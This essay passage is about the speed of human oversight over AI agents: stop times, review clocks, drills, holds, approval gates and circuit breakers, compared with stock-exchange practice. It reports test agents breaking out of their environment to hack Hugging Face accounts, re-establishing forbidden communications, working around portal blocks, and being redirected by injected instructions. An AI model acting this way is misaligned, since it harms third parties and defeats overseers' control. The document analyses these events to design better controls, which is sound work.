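| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, at first without connecting it to Hugging Face |
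| 20 July | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

How quickly OpenAI responded depends on which warning sign we count from. It had stopped the tests and identified the victim about a day after the alert on 19 July, 23 days after the alert on 27 June, and about eight weeks after the sign in late May. Only the one-day figure looks good, but it counts from an alert that came after the break-in was over. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and the May sign came more than six weeks before it.

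Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. These two failures need different remedies. On 27 June the monitoring worked and people looked into the alert, but they let the test continue. An alert about hacking is easy to explain away during a hacking test. More monitoring would not have helped with that decision, but a rule that agents must stay inside the test environment might have.

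The people who saw the activity in May were not the people who later had to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. An organisation measuring its response time should therefore record when each responsible person learned of a problem. Counting the whole company as knowing what one team knows hides the delay in passing the news on.

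The account of May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident at OpenAI's request, but that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* later reported an independent researcher's finding that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently probed the site on 13 May. Researchers found no evidence that this led to a breach, but thought it went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed that day's event. If the researchers are right, the first sign came about two weeks before any OpenAI team is known to have noticed anything.

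Carrying out the stop took longer than the timeline suggests. OpenAI thought its repairs on 5 and 6 July had fixed the problem, and they happened to wipe the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. After the attack, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. On 29 July they found another version from that family and shut it down too. The stop began on 20 July and took nine days, by the strict measure of when the system last acted.

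Other developers may have had similar delays without knowing it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Such a search can find old incidents, but usually too late to interrupt them.

OpenAI has now set itself time limits. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's report expects staff to make this pause, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes it as automatic. The company is still working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

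An hour is much shorter than eight weeks, but the invented ministry would still lose $6 million in that time. The target also starts only when the monitor flags something, so it doesn't limit how long an agent may misbehave before then. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it has since tuned that monitoring to recognise this type of behaviour. The claim is therefore weak evidence about how well the monitoring would detect a different kind of incident.

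### Time to build and time to check

Developers need a similar comparison for new models, measured in months. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers, or clocks, for each generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. The researchers avoid the phrase "time to understand" because a review can end on an agreed date, but understanding may never be complete.

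Rosenbacke and colleagues are mainly concerned about review debt, the unresolved questions and incidents that a developer carries from one generation of AI systems into the next. They do not think people have lost control once review takes longer than training, because they see no reason why an adequate review must be shorter. They treat a widening gap between the two only as a warning.

Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, and reviewing each one after release takes six months. Two years after the developer starts work, it has released six models, and a single team reviewing them in turn has finished three reviews. Hiring a second team clears the queue, but adding teams doesn't make any single review faster. The review of each model still ends two months after the next model's release, too late to affect the decision to release that next model.

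The proposal therefore adds a rule, also published in advance, for what reviewers must complete before the developer takes the next important step. The rule might require certain tests, a review of serious incidents, and a decision either to resolve each known uncertainty or to accept it openly. Such a rule could matter even within a week. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, the leaders responsible still did not appreciate what colleagues had seen in May. Requiring someone to first collect every report about those agents might have brought this to their attention, although they could still have misjudged it.

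A developer could publish both clocks next week without permission. It could also manipulate them, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this to happen as soon as the numbers matter. The developer might start the building clock late or stop it early. It might declare a review finished on time even though the reviewers had not understood the model, or define completion so narrowly that it excludes the awkward questions.

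An independent supervisor would keep both clocks and the raw logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change in the counting rules. The building clock would record separate stages from the first training run onwards, so that nobody could quietly move its start. Until such a supervisor exists, the developer would keep the clocks itself and disclose that it does. These precautions make cheating easier to spot, but somebody still has to judge whether a review was good enough.

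Even accurate timings do not measure safety, because the length of a review does not show how good it was. A developer could also make its ratio look better by building more slowly without improving its checks. Outsiders would probably learn more from a dated list of unresolved findings than from the two numbers alone, since they could see which questions were still open when the next model came out. Some of those findings would describe security weaknesses, so the public version might have to omit details.

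### Rehearsing the stop

The ministry's written figure of 45 minutes is an estimate until a drill measures it. The drill also shows whether the alert reaches someone who is awake, whether that person believes they are allowed to stop the system, and whether the payments actually stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a claimed power to stop a system only if someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. Otherwise, they want the organisation to admit that it has done neither.

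The Knight case shows that a review on paper can reveal little. The rule Knight broke already required brokers to review their controls regularly and their chief executives to certify them every year. Knight carried out reviews, but its first assessment mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Staff later disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or just identify it. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the loss. If the technology team had rehearsed disconnecting the order system, Knight could have discovered that nobody had told the team when to do it. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

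Other industries must test the response itself. Makers of airliners with more than 44 seats have to show American regulators that everyone aboard can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. This requires a live demonstration unless the regulators accept a combination of analysis and other tests. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires stock exchanges to test their backup plans with selected member firms at least once a year. These tests are practice for recovery more than for stopping, but they include the outside firms whose systems also have to work.

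Under the international convention on safety at sea, every crew member must take part in a fire drill and an abandon-ship drill each month. If more than a quarter of the crew have not drilled on that particular ship in the previous month, the crew must hold both drills within 24 hours of leaving port. A similar rule would suit AI agents, because a procedure for stopping an agent that once worked may fail after a ministry changes the model, the tools or the staff on duty.

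Drills can do damage. In October 2011 Knight tested its recovery plans over a weekend using artificial data. One trading desk kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by adding a check of the test data to its checklist and restricting the system involved, but it did not examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. To reduce the risk, a ministry could first run the drill on a copy of its payment system, then stop a small share of the live agents, and check that everything has returned to normal before ending the drill.

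Staff who know the date of a drill will be at their desks, so some drills should come without warning and at inconvenient hours. The planted fault should also vary, or people will get fast at solving one familiar problem. Even then, the result is probably a best case, because the agents in a drill usually stop when told to, whereas OpenAI's agents re-established their forbidden communications within days of losing them.

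Even a best-case estimate is useful to whoever sets the terms for the agents. If the official with authority takes 90 minutes to reach on a Sunday, the ministry's response time is 105 minutes and the fault costs $10.5 million. Parliament can then decide, before any fault occurs, whether the agents should make payments on Sundays.

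## Setting speed limits on what AI systems may do

The ministry in the payments example takes 45 minutes to stop its agents but can afford only 10 minutes of wrong payments. If it can't respond faster, it has to slow the agents down. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets in which AI agents trade with one another, recommends putting such limits in place in advance. (Limits on how fast companies develop new models raise a further problem, since rivals may not accept them.)

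The ministry could cap the number of actions per minute, delay each action before it takes effect, handle requests in batches, or require a separate party's approval for some actions (an authorisation gate). These measures slow different things and help different people, though people often call them all "friction".

| Instrument | What it slows | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | The total number of actions, though each one is still immediate | Anyone who can do a lot with few actions, or act under several names |
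| Compulsory delay | The effect of each action, though the total stays the same | Whoever can cancel an action while it waits |
| Batching | Requests that arrive early, until the batch closes | Slower participants, who no longer lose by arriving slightly later |
| Authorisation gate | Only the actions that need approval | The approver, and people who can easily reach the approver |

### One fault under four limits

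A cap on the payment rate could keep the cost of a 45-minute fault within parliament's limit of $1 million. At 44 payments of $500 a minute, or $22,000, the fault would cost $990,000. But the agents normally make 200 payments a minute, so the ministry could send only 22% of what it owes. A cap this tight makes sense only for agents that are idle most of the time.

A cap also has to apply to the right quantity. An agent that makes 44 payments of $50,000 each in a minute would stay within the limit while losing $2.2 million. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money on people's behalf, limits spending by the day, week and month, but a burst of payments could still use up the rest of a day's budget within seconds. This ministry's daily budget is $144 million, so it would need a limit on dollars per minute as well as per day. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes agents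 that make routine payments under spending limits combined with lists of approved recipients. Such a list would stop payments to strangers, but it would not stop a payment to the wrong pensioner.

Charging for each action is an alternative to capping the number of actions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests automatically raising transaction costs for unusually fast agents when a market shows signs of trouble. If the charge were permanent, it would mostly slow those who can't afford it.

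With a compulsory delay, the agents can keep making 200 payments a minute, but the bank holds each one for a fixed time before sending it. If the hold is 60 minutes, no wrong payment has left when staff stop the agents after 45, and the ministry can recall all 9,000. If the hold is 30 minutes, the payments from the first 15 minutes have gone, at a cost of $1.5 million. In general:

permanent loss = loss per minute × (response time − hold)

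No money is lost if the hold is longer than the response time. The hour-long hold leaves 15 minutes to spare, which staff may need because they have to cancel 9,000 queued payments as well as stop the agents. On a Sunday, when the response takes 105 minutes, the same hold would still allow a loss of $4.5 million, so the ministry might use a two-hour hold at weekends.

No practical hold would deal with the quieter 2% fault, which staff take three days to notice. An hour's hold would recover only $120,000 of the roughly $8.6 million lost. Holds work well against slow decisions, but slow detection usually lasts too long for them to help.

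Batching protects the ministry much less reliably. Suppose the bank sends all waiting payments once an hour, on the hour. If a fault starts at 10:05, the ministry loses nothing, because staff stop the agents at 10:50. If it starts at 10:16, the bank sends 44 minutes of wrong payments at 11:00, one minute before staff stop the agents, and the ministry loses $4.4 million. To be safe, the bank would have to close each batch and then hold it for another hour.

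Batches are more useful when people compete for something scarce. If the ministry opened a fund for 1,000 households and gave grants to the first eligible applicants, households with AI agents might take all the grants within seconds. If the ministry instead considered all applications from the first week together, these households would gain nothing from their speed. The ministry would then need another way to choose among applicants, such as need or a lottery, and parliament should decide which to use.

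An authorisation gate on every payment would be very expensive. If checking one takes 30 seconds, 200 payments a minute would keep 100 reviewers busy day and night. A gate is therefore practical only for a small share of payments. *AESP* also warns that someone who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without looking. The main advantage of a gate is that it holds a payment until someone approves it, whereas a delayed payment goes out at the end of the hour even if nobody has checked it.

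### What stock exchanges found when they slowed trading

IEX, an American trading venue that opened in 2013 and became a full stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). This is 35 to 70 times the typical winning margin in the London trading races. Yet a trader who is 10 microseconds ahead before the delay is still 10 microseconds ahead after it. IEX protects some investors by using undelayed market data to update the prices of certain orders already on its books, so a fast trader who tries to trade at an old price arrives too late.

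Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, compared equal and unequal delays in an experiment with 56 management students in Toronto. The students played 32 rounds in groups of three. Each round offered a profitable trade to whoever reached the market first, while a computer playing the dealer tried to withdraw the offer. Before trading, students could spend part of an allowance to speed up their orders.

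Without a delay, the students spent 75% of the allowance on speed. A delay that applied to everyone, including the computer, made little difference. When only the students had to wait, they spent about 20% less, and making that delay two seconds longer cut spending by a further 8%. They still raced because they had to beat one another as well as the computer.

The experiment was small, and its delays were thousands of times longer than those on a real exchange. But the finding on equal delays hardly depends on the students, since adding the same wait to every order can't change which one arrives first. Similarly, a uniform hold on AI agents' actions gives an overseer time to cancel them but leaves companies with about as much reason as before to build the fastest agent.

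The evidence from real exchanges is harder to interpret. Khapko and Zoican cite a 2019 study by Hu, which found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed after regulators approved IEX as an exchange. IEX had already been using its delay for more than two years, so the study is better evidence of the effect of IEX's change in status than of the effect of the delay.

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in 2015. It applied only to orders that accepted an existing offer, so dealers could withdraw their offers without waiting. One team of economists found that trading became harder across the Canadian market, because fast dealers saw trades on other exchanges and withdrew their offers on Alpha before the delayed orders arrived. Another team found no effect on the market as a whole. Alpha had changed its fees at the same time, so it is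 hard to tell which team was right.

The ministry's hold deliberately has the same imbalance. The ministry can cancel a payment at any moment during the hour, but the supplier can't rely on the money until the hour is over. A careful supplier would wait before shipping anything, so the hold slows the supplier's business too.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change in 2015, called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then fill them all at a single price, ignoring which came first within the interval. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds would matter only when the auction closed between the two orders, about one time in 10,000. Traders would have to compete on price.

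A laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas, cited by Khapko and Zoican, found that batch auctions made trading easier than continuous trading. This supports the direction of Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of what investors would save, though neither result comes from observing a working exchange switch to batch auctions.

Far more exchanges chose delays than batch auctions, because a delay is easy to add and batch auctions would mean rebuilding the trading system. By mid-2019, exchanges in the United States, Canada and Germany had introduced delays. Khapko and Zoican also point out that exchanges adopt delays to win business from one another, so the popularity of delays is weak evidence that they help the public.

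### Gates in a simulation of superintelligence

The delays on stock exchanges affect traders who are all about equally fast. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that when one agent is much more capable than another, gates slow the more capable one disproportionately.

Luuk's simulated agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, and it can test some of them only after confirming others, much as an engineer needs a working battery before testing an electric car. In the main digital scenario, the agent starts with 10 confirmed and must find the rest among 900 duds. A real hypothesis can also fail, because its value depends on which others the agent has adopted. Each test takes one unit of time, however intelligent the agent is.

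Intelligence is a number, β, between 0 and 1. At each step the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would help, the chance of picking a helpful one is β + (1 − β)r. Luuk's intelligence multiplier compares this chance for two agents:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and a regular agent a β of 0.1. If half of the hypotheses would help, M is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, because guessing works well. If one in a hundred would help, M is 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. As r, the share of hypotheses that would help, approaches zero, M approaches 0.9/0.1, so by this measure the superintelligent agent can never be more than nine times as fast as the regular one.

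The formula assumes that the pool of hypotheses stays the same, but in the simulation it shrinks as the agent tests them. Luuk therefore also measured the multiplier directly, as the regular agent's average time to find every improvement within its reach divided by the superintelligent agent's average time. The full experiment had six scenarios and five levels of intelligence, with 100 runs of each combination.

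Luuk then added ten gates to the hypotheses that most others depended on. Testing a gated hypothesis took 20 units of time instead of one in the digital scenario, and 500 instead of 100 in the physical scenario.

| Scenario | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
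| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital scenario, the gates made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. The regular agent was already spending most of its time on duds, so waiting at gates added proportionally less than it did for the superintelligent agent, which wasted almost no time elsewhere. The superintelligent agent also put off the gates because it weighed each gain against the time it would take, and eventually it had little else left to test.

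These ratios overstate how well the gates closed the gap. The gates delayed the regular agent by about 56 units of time and the superintelligent agent by only 41, so the superintelligent agent's lead grew from 80 units to almost 95. The gates therefore don't help a slower rival, but they do help an institution watching the superintelligent agent, because that agent now takes 51.5 units instead of 10.5. If the institution needs 30 units to respond, it can do so in time only with the gates.

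Luuk's gates also act only as compulsory delays, because nobody in the simulation reads or refuses requests. A real approver might stop a dangerous action altogether, or approve it in a second without reading the request.

Luuk says that the simulation is not a model of deployed AI systems and that it leaves out competitive races. Races matter because, on the digital figures, a company that used gates would take almost five times as long as a rival with an equally capable agent and no gates. Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken gates over time because they slow work down. The simulated agents also can't bypass a gate, whereas Luuk accepts that a real one might, especially where everything it needs is digital. The fall from 8.6 to 2.8 therefore illustrates well how waiting can come to dominate a fast agent's time, but a designer shouldn't use it to predict how much a gate would slow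 a real system.

### Delays between agents of different organisations

The ministry can impose a hold on its own agents. A hold is harder to arrange between agents from different organisations, since no single organisation controls both sides. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, lists two such delays as possible controls but doesn't recommend either as government policy.

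Reid and colleagues would use mandatory transaction delays to prevent runaway reactions, an idea they take from a 2025 paper by Hadfield and Koh. Suppose millions of households have agents that look for the cheapest electricity. One supplier cuts its price slightly and all the agents switch to it. The surge in demand makes it raise its price, and the agents all leave for the next supplier. A compulsory wait between an agent's decision and the switch would give suppliers and regulators time to respond. Reid and colleagues also expect the wait to dampen the swings.

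A delay is more likely to provide extra time than to dampen swings. If every agent decides on Monday and has to wait a day, they will all switch on Tuesday, and the supplier will face the same surge. The swings could even get larger, because the agents would be acting on an outdated price. Giving each agent a different wait, spread over a week, would reduce the surge more. In theory, random waits might encourage people to invest in speed, since a fast actor can profit when a competitor draws a long wait, but Khapko and Zoican found no significant difference between random and fixed delays in their experiment.

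The other proposal is a clearance period, during which either organisation can cancel a deal its agent has made. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 and corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The company could cancel the deal during a clearance period. Otherwise, it would have to use the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may have shipped the goods by then.

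A marketplace can write either delay into its software and membership terms, but the open internet has no operator to make agents wait. Some designers also want agents' payments to be much faster. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting agents trade over blockchains, aims for confirmation in under a tenth of a second. An hour's hold is 36,000 times as long as a tenth of a second.

Those designers have a reasonable complaint about uniform delays, which burden small jobs the most. *Agent-OSI* (2026) measured this on a test network where confirming a payment took about 1.8 seconds. Confirmation took up about 30% of the total time when one agent paid another to generate content, and 98% for a quick request to a simple tool. *Agent-OSI* suggests confirming small payments in batches or letting work continue while a payment is being confirmed. A regulator could similarly exempt small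 payments from a hold, as long as it also capped their total.

### Signs that a limit is failing

A limit may look successful because the work it was meant to slow has moved elsewhere. If the ministry holds payments made through its bank, staff under pressure might let the agents use prepaid cards. Agents can also move their work elsewhere on their own, or outsiders can cause them to. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from a bot they controlled. The ministry should therefore compare the payments that went through the hold with all the money that left its accounts. A growing gap is a warning sign, as is any unapproved connection in the agents' logs.

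Part of the problem is how persistently an agent works around obstacles, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal's blocks. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring how persistently a model pursues a goal, how independently it operates and how rigid its preferences are, then adjusting these properties inside the model, with stricter limits for riskier uses. Nobody has yet shown that this method works across different agents and tasks. If it did, it would complement a speed limit, because a less persistent agent should be less likely to look for a way around the limit.

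People and agents can also split their actions to stay under a cap. If payments above $10,000 need approval, a cluster of payments at $9,900 suggests splitting, particularly if they go to the same recipient. Splitting is even easier when the cap applies to each agent and anyone can create more agents. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person. With a cap of 44 actions a minute per agent, an average owner could still take almost 3,900 actions a minute. The cap therefore has to apply to the owner, which requires a reliable way to identify the owner.

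Exemptions tend to grow because each one seems reasonable. Someone needs an urgent payment, a large supplier asks for faster settlement, or a department shows that it has never made a mistake. With a 60-minute hold and a 45-minute response, the ministry loses money only on exempt payments. If these are 10% of payments by value, the fault costs $450,000. Above about 22%, the loss exceeds the $1 million parliament allowed. The ministry should publish this percentage every month and give each exemption an end date, so that someone has to argue for renewing it.

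Limits can slow defenders as much as attackers, as MakerDAO's engineers feared a voting delay would. The ministry would face the same problem if an order to cancel payments had to wait behind them in the queue. Thomson Reuters avoided this on one trading system in 2016 by delaying every order except cancellations. The ministry could likewise exempt commands that only stop a payment or remove an agent's permissions from the hold. A drill would show whether stops take longer to carry out than they did before the hold.

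Exempting stops from the delay can do harm, since stopping a pension can hurt someone as badly as paying the wrong person. But the ministry can usually release a stopped payment later the same day, while it may never recover one it has already sent.

### Matching the limit to what people can undo

If the bank can recall any payment until midnight, the ministry already has what amounts to a long hold, and an extra hold would help only with payments made after 11:15 at night. Reversible actions like these can run at full speed, provided that the ministry keeps good records and has tested the recall. The test should use realistic cases, because a bank that can recall one payment may not be able to recall 9,000 in an evening, and some recipients will have spent the money.

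A hold suits actions that nobody can undo but that staff could recognise as wrong within the hour, such as sending a file to another organisation. The ministry can't control the file once the other organisation has it, so any check has to come before it leaves. If the file contains the medical records of a whole city, a hold is probably not enough, because the file will go out when the hold ends even if the official on duty is asleep. An authorisation gate is justified in such cases.

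Some steps are easy to undo but make many other actions possible. Removing a new recipient from the approved list takes only a moment, but an agent could send that recipient a great deal of money before anyone does so. For a similar reason, Luuk put the simulated gates on the hypotheses that most others depended on. The ministry might need to approve a few dozen new recipients a day, compared with 288,000 payments.

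For other actions, waiting does the permanent harm. A family that has lost its home in a flood may need money for food within the hour, so paying them quickly matters more than being able to recall the payment. The ministry could send emergency payments at once but cap them at $10,000 a minute in total. A fault could then cost at most $450,000 in 45 minutes, or about $1 million on a Sunday. The cap would be far too low after a real flood, so parliament should also decide in advance who may raise it and for how long.

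## Building circuit breakers

A circuit breaker lets the ministry's agents run at full speed until a measure crosses a preset threshold, then halts or slows them without waiting for anyone to decide. A speed limit, by contrast, slows them all year to reduce the cost of a fault on a single day. If a circuit breaker stops payments three minutes after a fault begins, the fault costs $300,000, compared with $4.5 million if staff have to notice it, discuss it and stop the agents themselves.

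With a circuit breaker, people still decide when to stop, but in advance. They have to choose what the breaker measures, where to set the threshold, what stops and for how long, what happens to work already under way, and what must be true before anything restarts. They also have to make sure that crossing the threshold triggers the stop. Knight Capital's account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders.

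American stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988 and have revised them several times, so most of the practical evidence comes from them.

### Two breakers on one afternoon

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Much of the selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff at the two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their investigation as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, a later study, quotes passages describing one automated program that sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

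Many traders had left stop orders, which tell the exchange to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. With so few buyers, one trader's automatic sale could push the price down far enough to set off another's. Duffy (2010) describes the last steps of the fall in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 points pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That set off more stop orders, which pushed the price to 1,059. Another 150 contracts sold there pushed it to 1,056, where there were still more stop orders.

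The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because a chain of stop orders would have moved the price by more than the 6 points it allowed, about half of 1%. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them and refused new market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

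Duffy was executive chairman of the company that owned the exchange, so he had an interest in crediting the pause. The timing supports him, and so does FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which reports that the program behind the heavy selling kept selling until 2:51. Prices therefore recovered while the largest seller was still selling. But one event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. The recovery was also incomplete. According to the FIA, a futures industry association, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

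A much broader breaker, designed to halt all share trading, did not trigger that afternoon. It required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10, 20 or 30%, depending on the time of day. The Dow fell by slightly less than 10%, and Duffy notes that by that hour only a 20% fall would have halted trading. The futures exchange's breaker suited the problem much better because it detected sales that set off further sales.

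### Choosing what to measure

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, makes a similar recommendation in an interview with Vereckey (*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*), saying that regulators should look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working and not rely on the price level alone. A large fall may just mean that investors have received very bad news. The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a breaker triggered by how violently prices are moving has milder side effects than one triggered by the price itself.

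The ministry could easily measure the wrong thing. When its agents pay the wrong people, they still make 200 payments a minute averaging $500, so a breaker based on the number or value of payments will never trip. A better breaker would count payments to accounts that the intended recipient has never used before. It would not detect a fault that paid the right people twice, so the ministry would need another measure for that, which would produce its own false alarms.

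*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests several measures for a market in which AI agents trade with one another. They include how quickly the number of transactions is rising, whether one group of agents is taking an unusual share of resources, and how fast agents are creating new tools. Unusual activity on any of these measures can have a good explanation. After a storm, for example, thousands of agents might be looking for a builder. The measures can help a designer spot unusual activity, but the designer would need other evidence to tell whether it was harmful.

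### The price of a false alarm

Suppose 1 in 100 of the ministry's payments normally goes to an unfamiliar account because people change banks. That is 2 payments in an average minute, but by chance some minutes will have 5 or 6. The breaker runs its test every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it wrongly halts payments about 1.4 times a day. At 0.001%, it does so about five times a year.

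Assuming people change banks independently, an alarm at 8 or more unfamiliar accounts in a minute has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and an alarm at 11 or more has one slightly below 0.001%. The ministry could also keep the lower threshold but wait for two minutes in a row that reach it. The table includes one more minute for payments to stop after the alarm.

| Alarm rule | False halts | Cost if every payment is wrong | Average cost if 2% are wrong |
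|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more in one minute | About 1.4 a day | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| 11 or more in one minute | About 4 a year | $200,000 | $54,000 |
| 8 or more, two minutes running | About 1 every two years | $300,000 | $42,000 |

Waiting for a second bad minute adds $100,000 to the cost of the obvious fault but nearly eliminates false halts. It also catches the 2% fault sooner, on average, than the threshold of 11 does. Staff took three days to notice that fault, which cost about $8.6 million. The breaker therefore saves the most money on the fault that people are slowest to notice, provided it measures something the fault changes.

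The first rule isn't obviously too sensitive if we consider only money. If a real fault occurs once a year, the rule produces about 526 false halts for each real one and saves $4.3 million, or roughly $8,000 per false halt. Delaying some payments for half an hour might cost less. But staff who have restarted the agents 500 times after finding nothing will probably restart them the next time without checking for a fault, so the breaker will save very little.

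The assumption of independence can also easily fail. If two banks merge, thousands of pensioners may get new account numbers on the same morning. The count would stay high for hours, so waiting for a second minute would not prevent the halt. The ministry could raise the threshold for that morning, but anyone able to do that could also raise it enough to make the breaker useless. Each change therefore needs an end date, just as an exemption from a hold does.

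### When people can see the threshold coming

In January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that would halt trading if the market fell 5%. It did so on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two halts, concludes that they failed to steady the market, made prices slower to adjust to news and contributed to volatility.

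The breaker may even have helped cause the falls that set it off. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how, using a mathematical model of trading with and without a breaker. Suppose the market is down 4% and trading stops at 5%. Investors who still hold shares when trading stops cannot sell them until it resumes, whatever news arrives in the meantime. Some can't accept that risk, so they sell now, and prices have to fall further to attract buyers. This brings the market closer to the threshold, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

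Chen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in E-mini trades between 2013 and 2020. As the price approached the nearest threshold, it swung more, large falls became more likely and trading increased. These findings match the model's predictions, but they are weaker evidence than the model's own comparison, which changes only the breaker. In real markets, bad news can bring prices near the threshold and also make investors trade more. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in individual shares approaching their own upper price limits. By one measure, this effect was six times as large when the market was within 3% of a breaker, though the study used only a small group of shares.

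The US experience is also disputed. After the Flash Crash, regulators lowered the market-wide thresholds to 7, 13 and 20%, WatersTechnology reported in *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The breaker had halted the market only once between 1988 and the start of 2020. As Covid-19 spread, the 7% threshold halted it four times, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, according to the SEC.

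Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices neared the threshold that month and would probably have been fine without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* concludes instead that the halts helped relieve pressure. The federation represents the exchanges that operate breakers, so it isn't neutral. The SEC sided with the exchanges and made the rules permanent in March 2022, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

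Chen's advice, which fits both cases, is to set a wider threshold where prices normally move more, as they do in China, because a tight one interrupts ordinary trading and triggers the magnet effect more often.

The effect depends on participants knowing that a halt is near and standing to lose by waiting. The ministry's own agents have nothing to lose from a halt, but people who claim payments do, so a rumour that payments will soon stop could cause a rush of claims. In a market of AI agents, an agent instructed to buy something by noon would have the same reason to hurry as an investor.

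*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes hiding details of the monitoring system from the agents so that they can't game it. This should also weaken the magnet effect. But the agents' owners can fairly claim a right to know the rules that can stop their business, especially if they share authority over the market. The operator could publish the rule and the threshold but keep the current reading private until after a halt.

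### What stops, and for how long

A halt that covers too little of a system may just move the problem elsewhere. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares, and orders went to other venues with no comparable protection. Duffy blames this for the continued fall in several shares. Accenture's shares, for example, traded at one cent within two minutes of New York slowing them. His third example, 3M, doesn't fit, because by the times he gives, its shares reached their lowest price almost five minutes before New York slowed them. Compliance Week reported that regulators also listed these differences between exchanges among the matters to examine.

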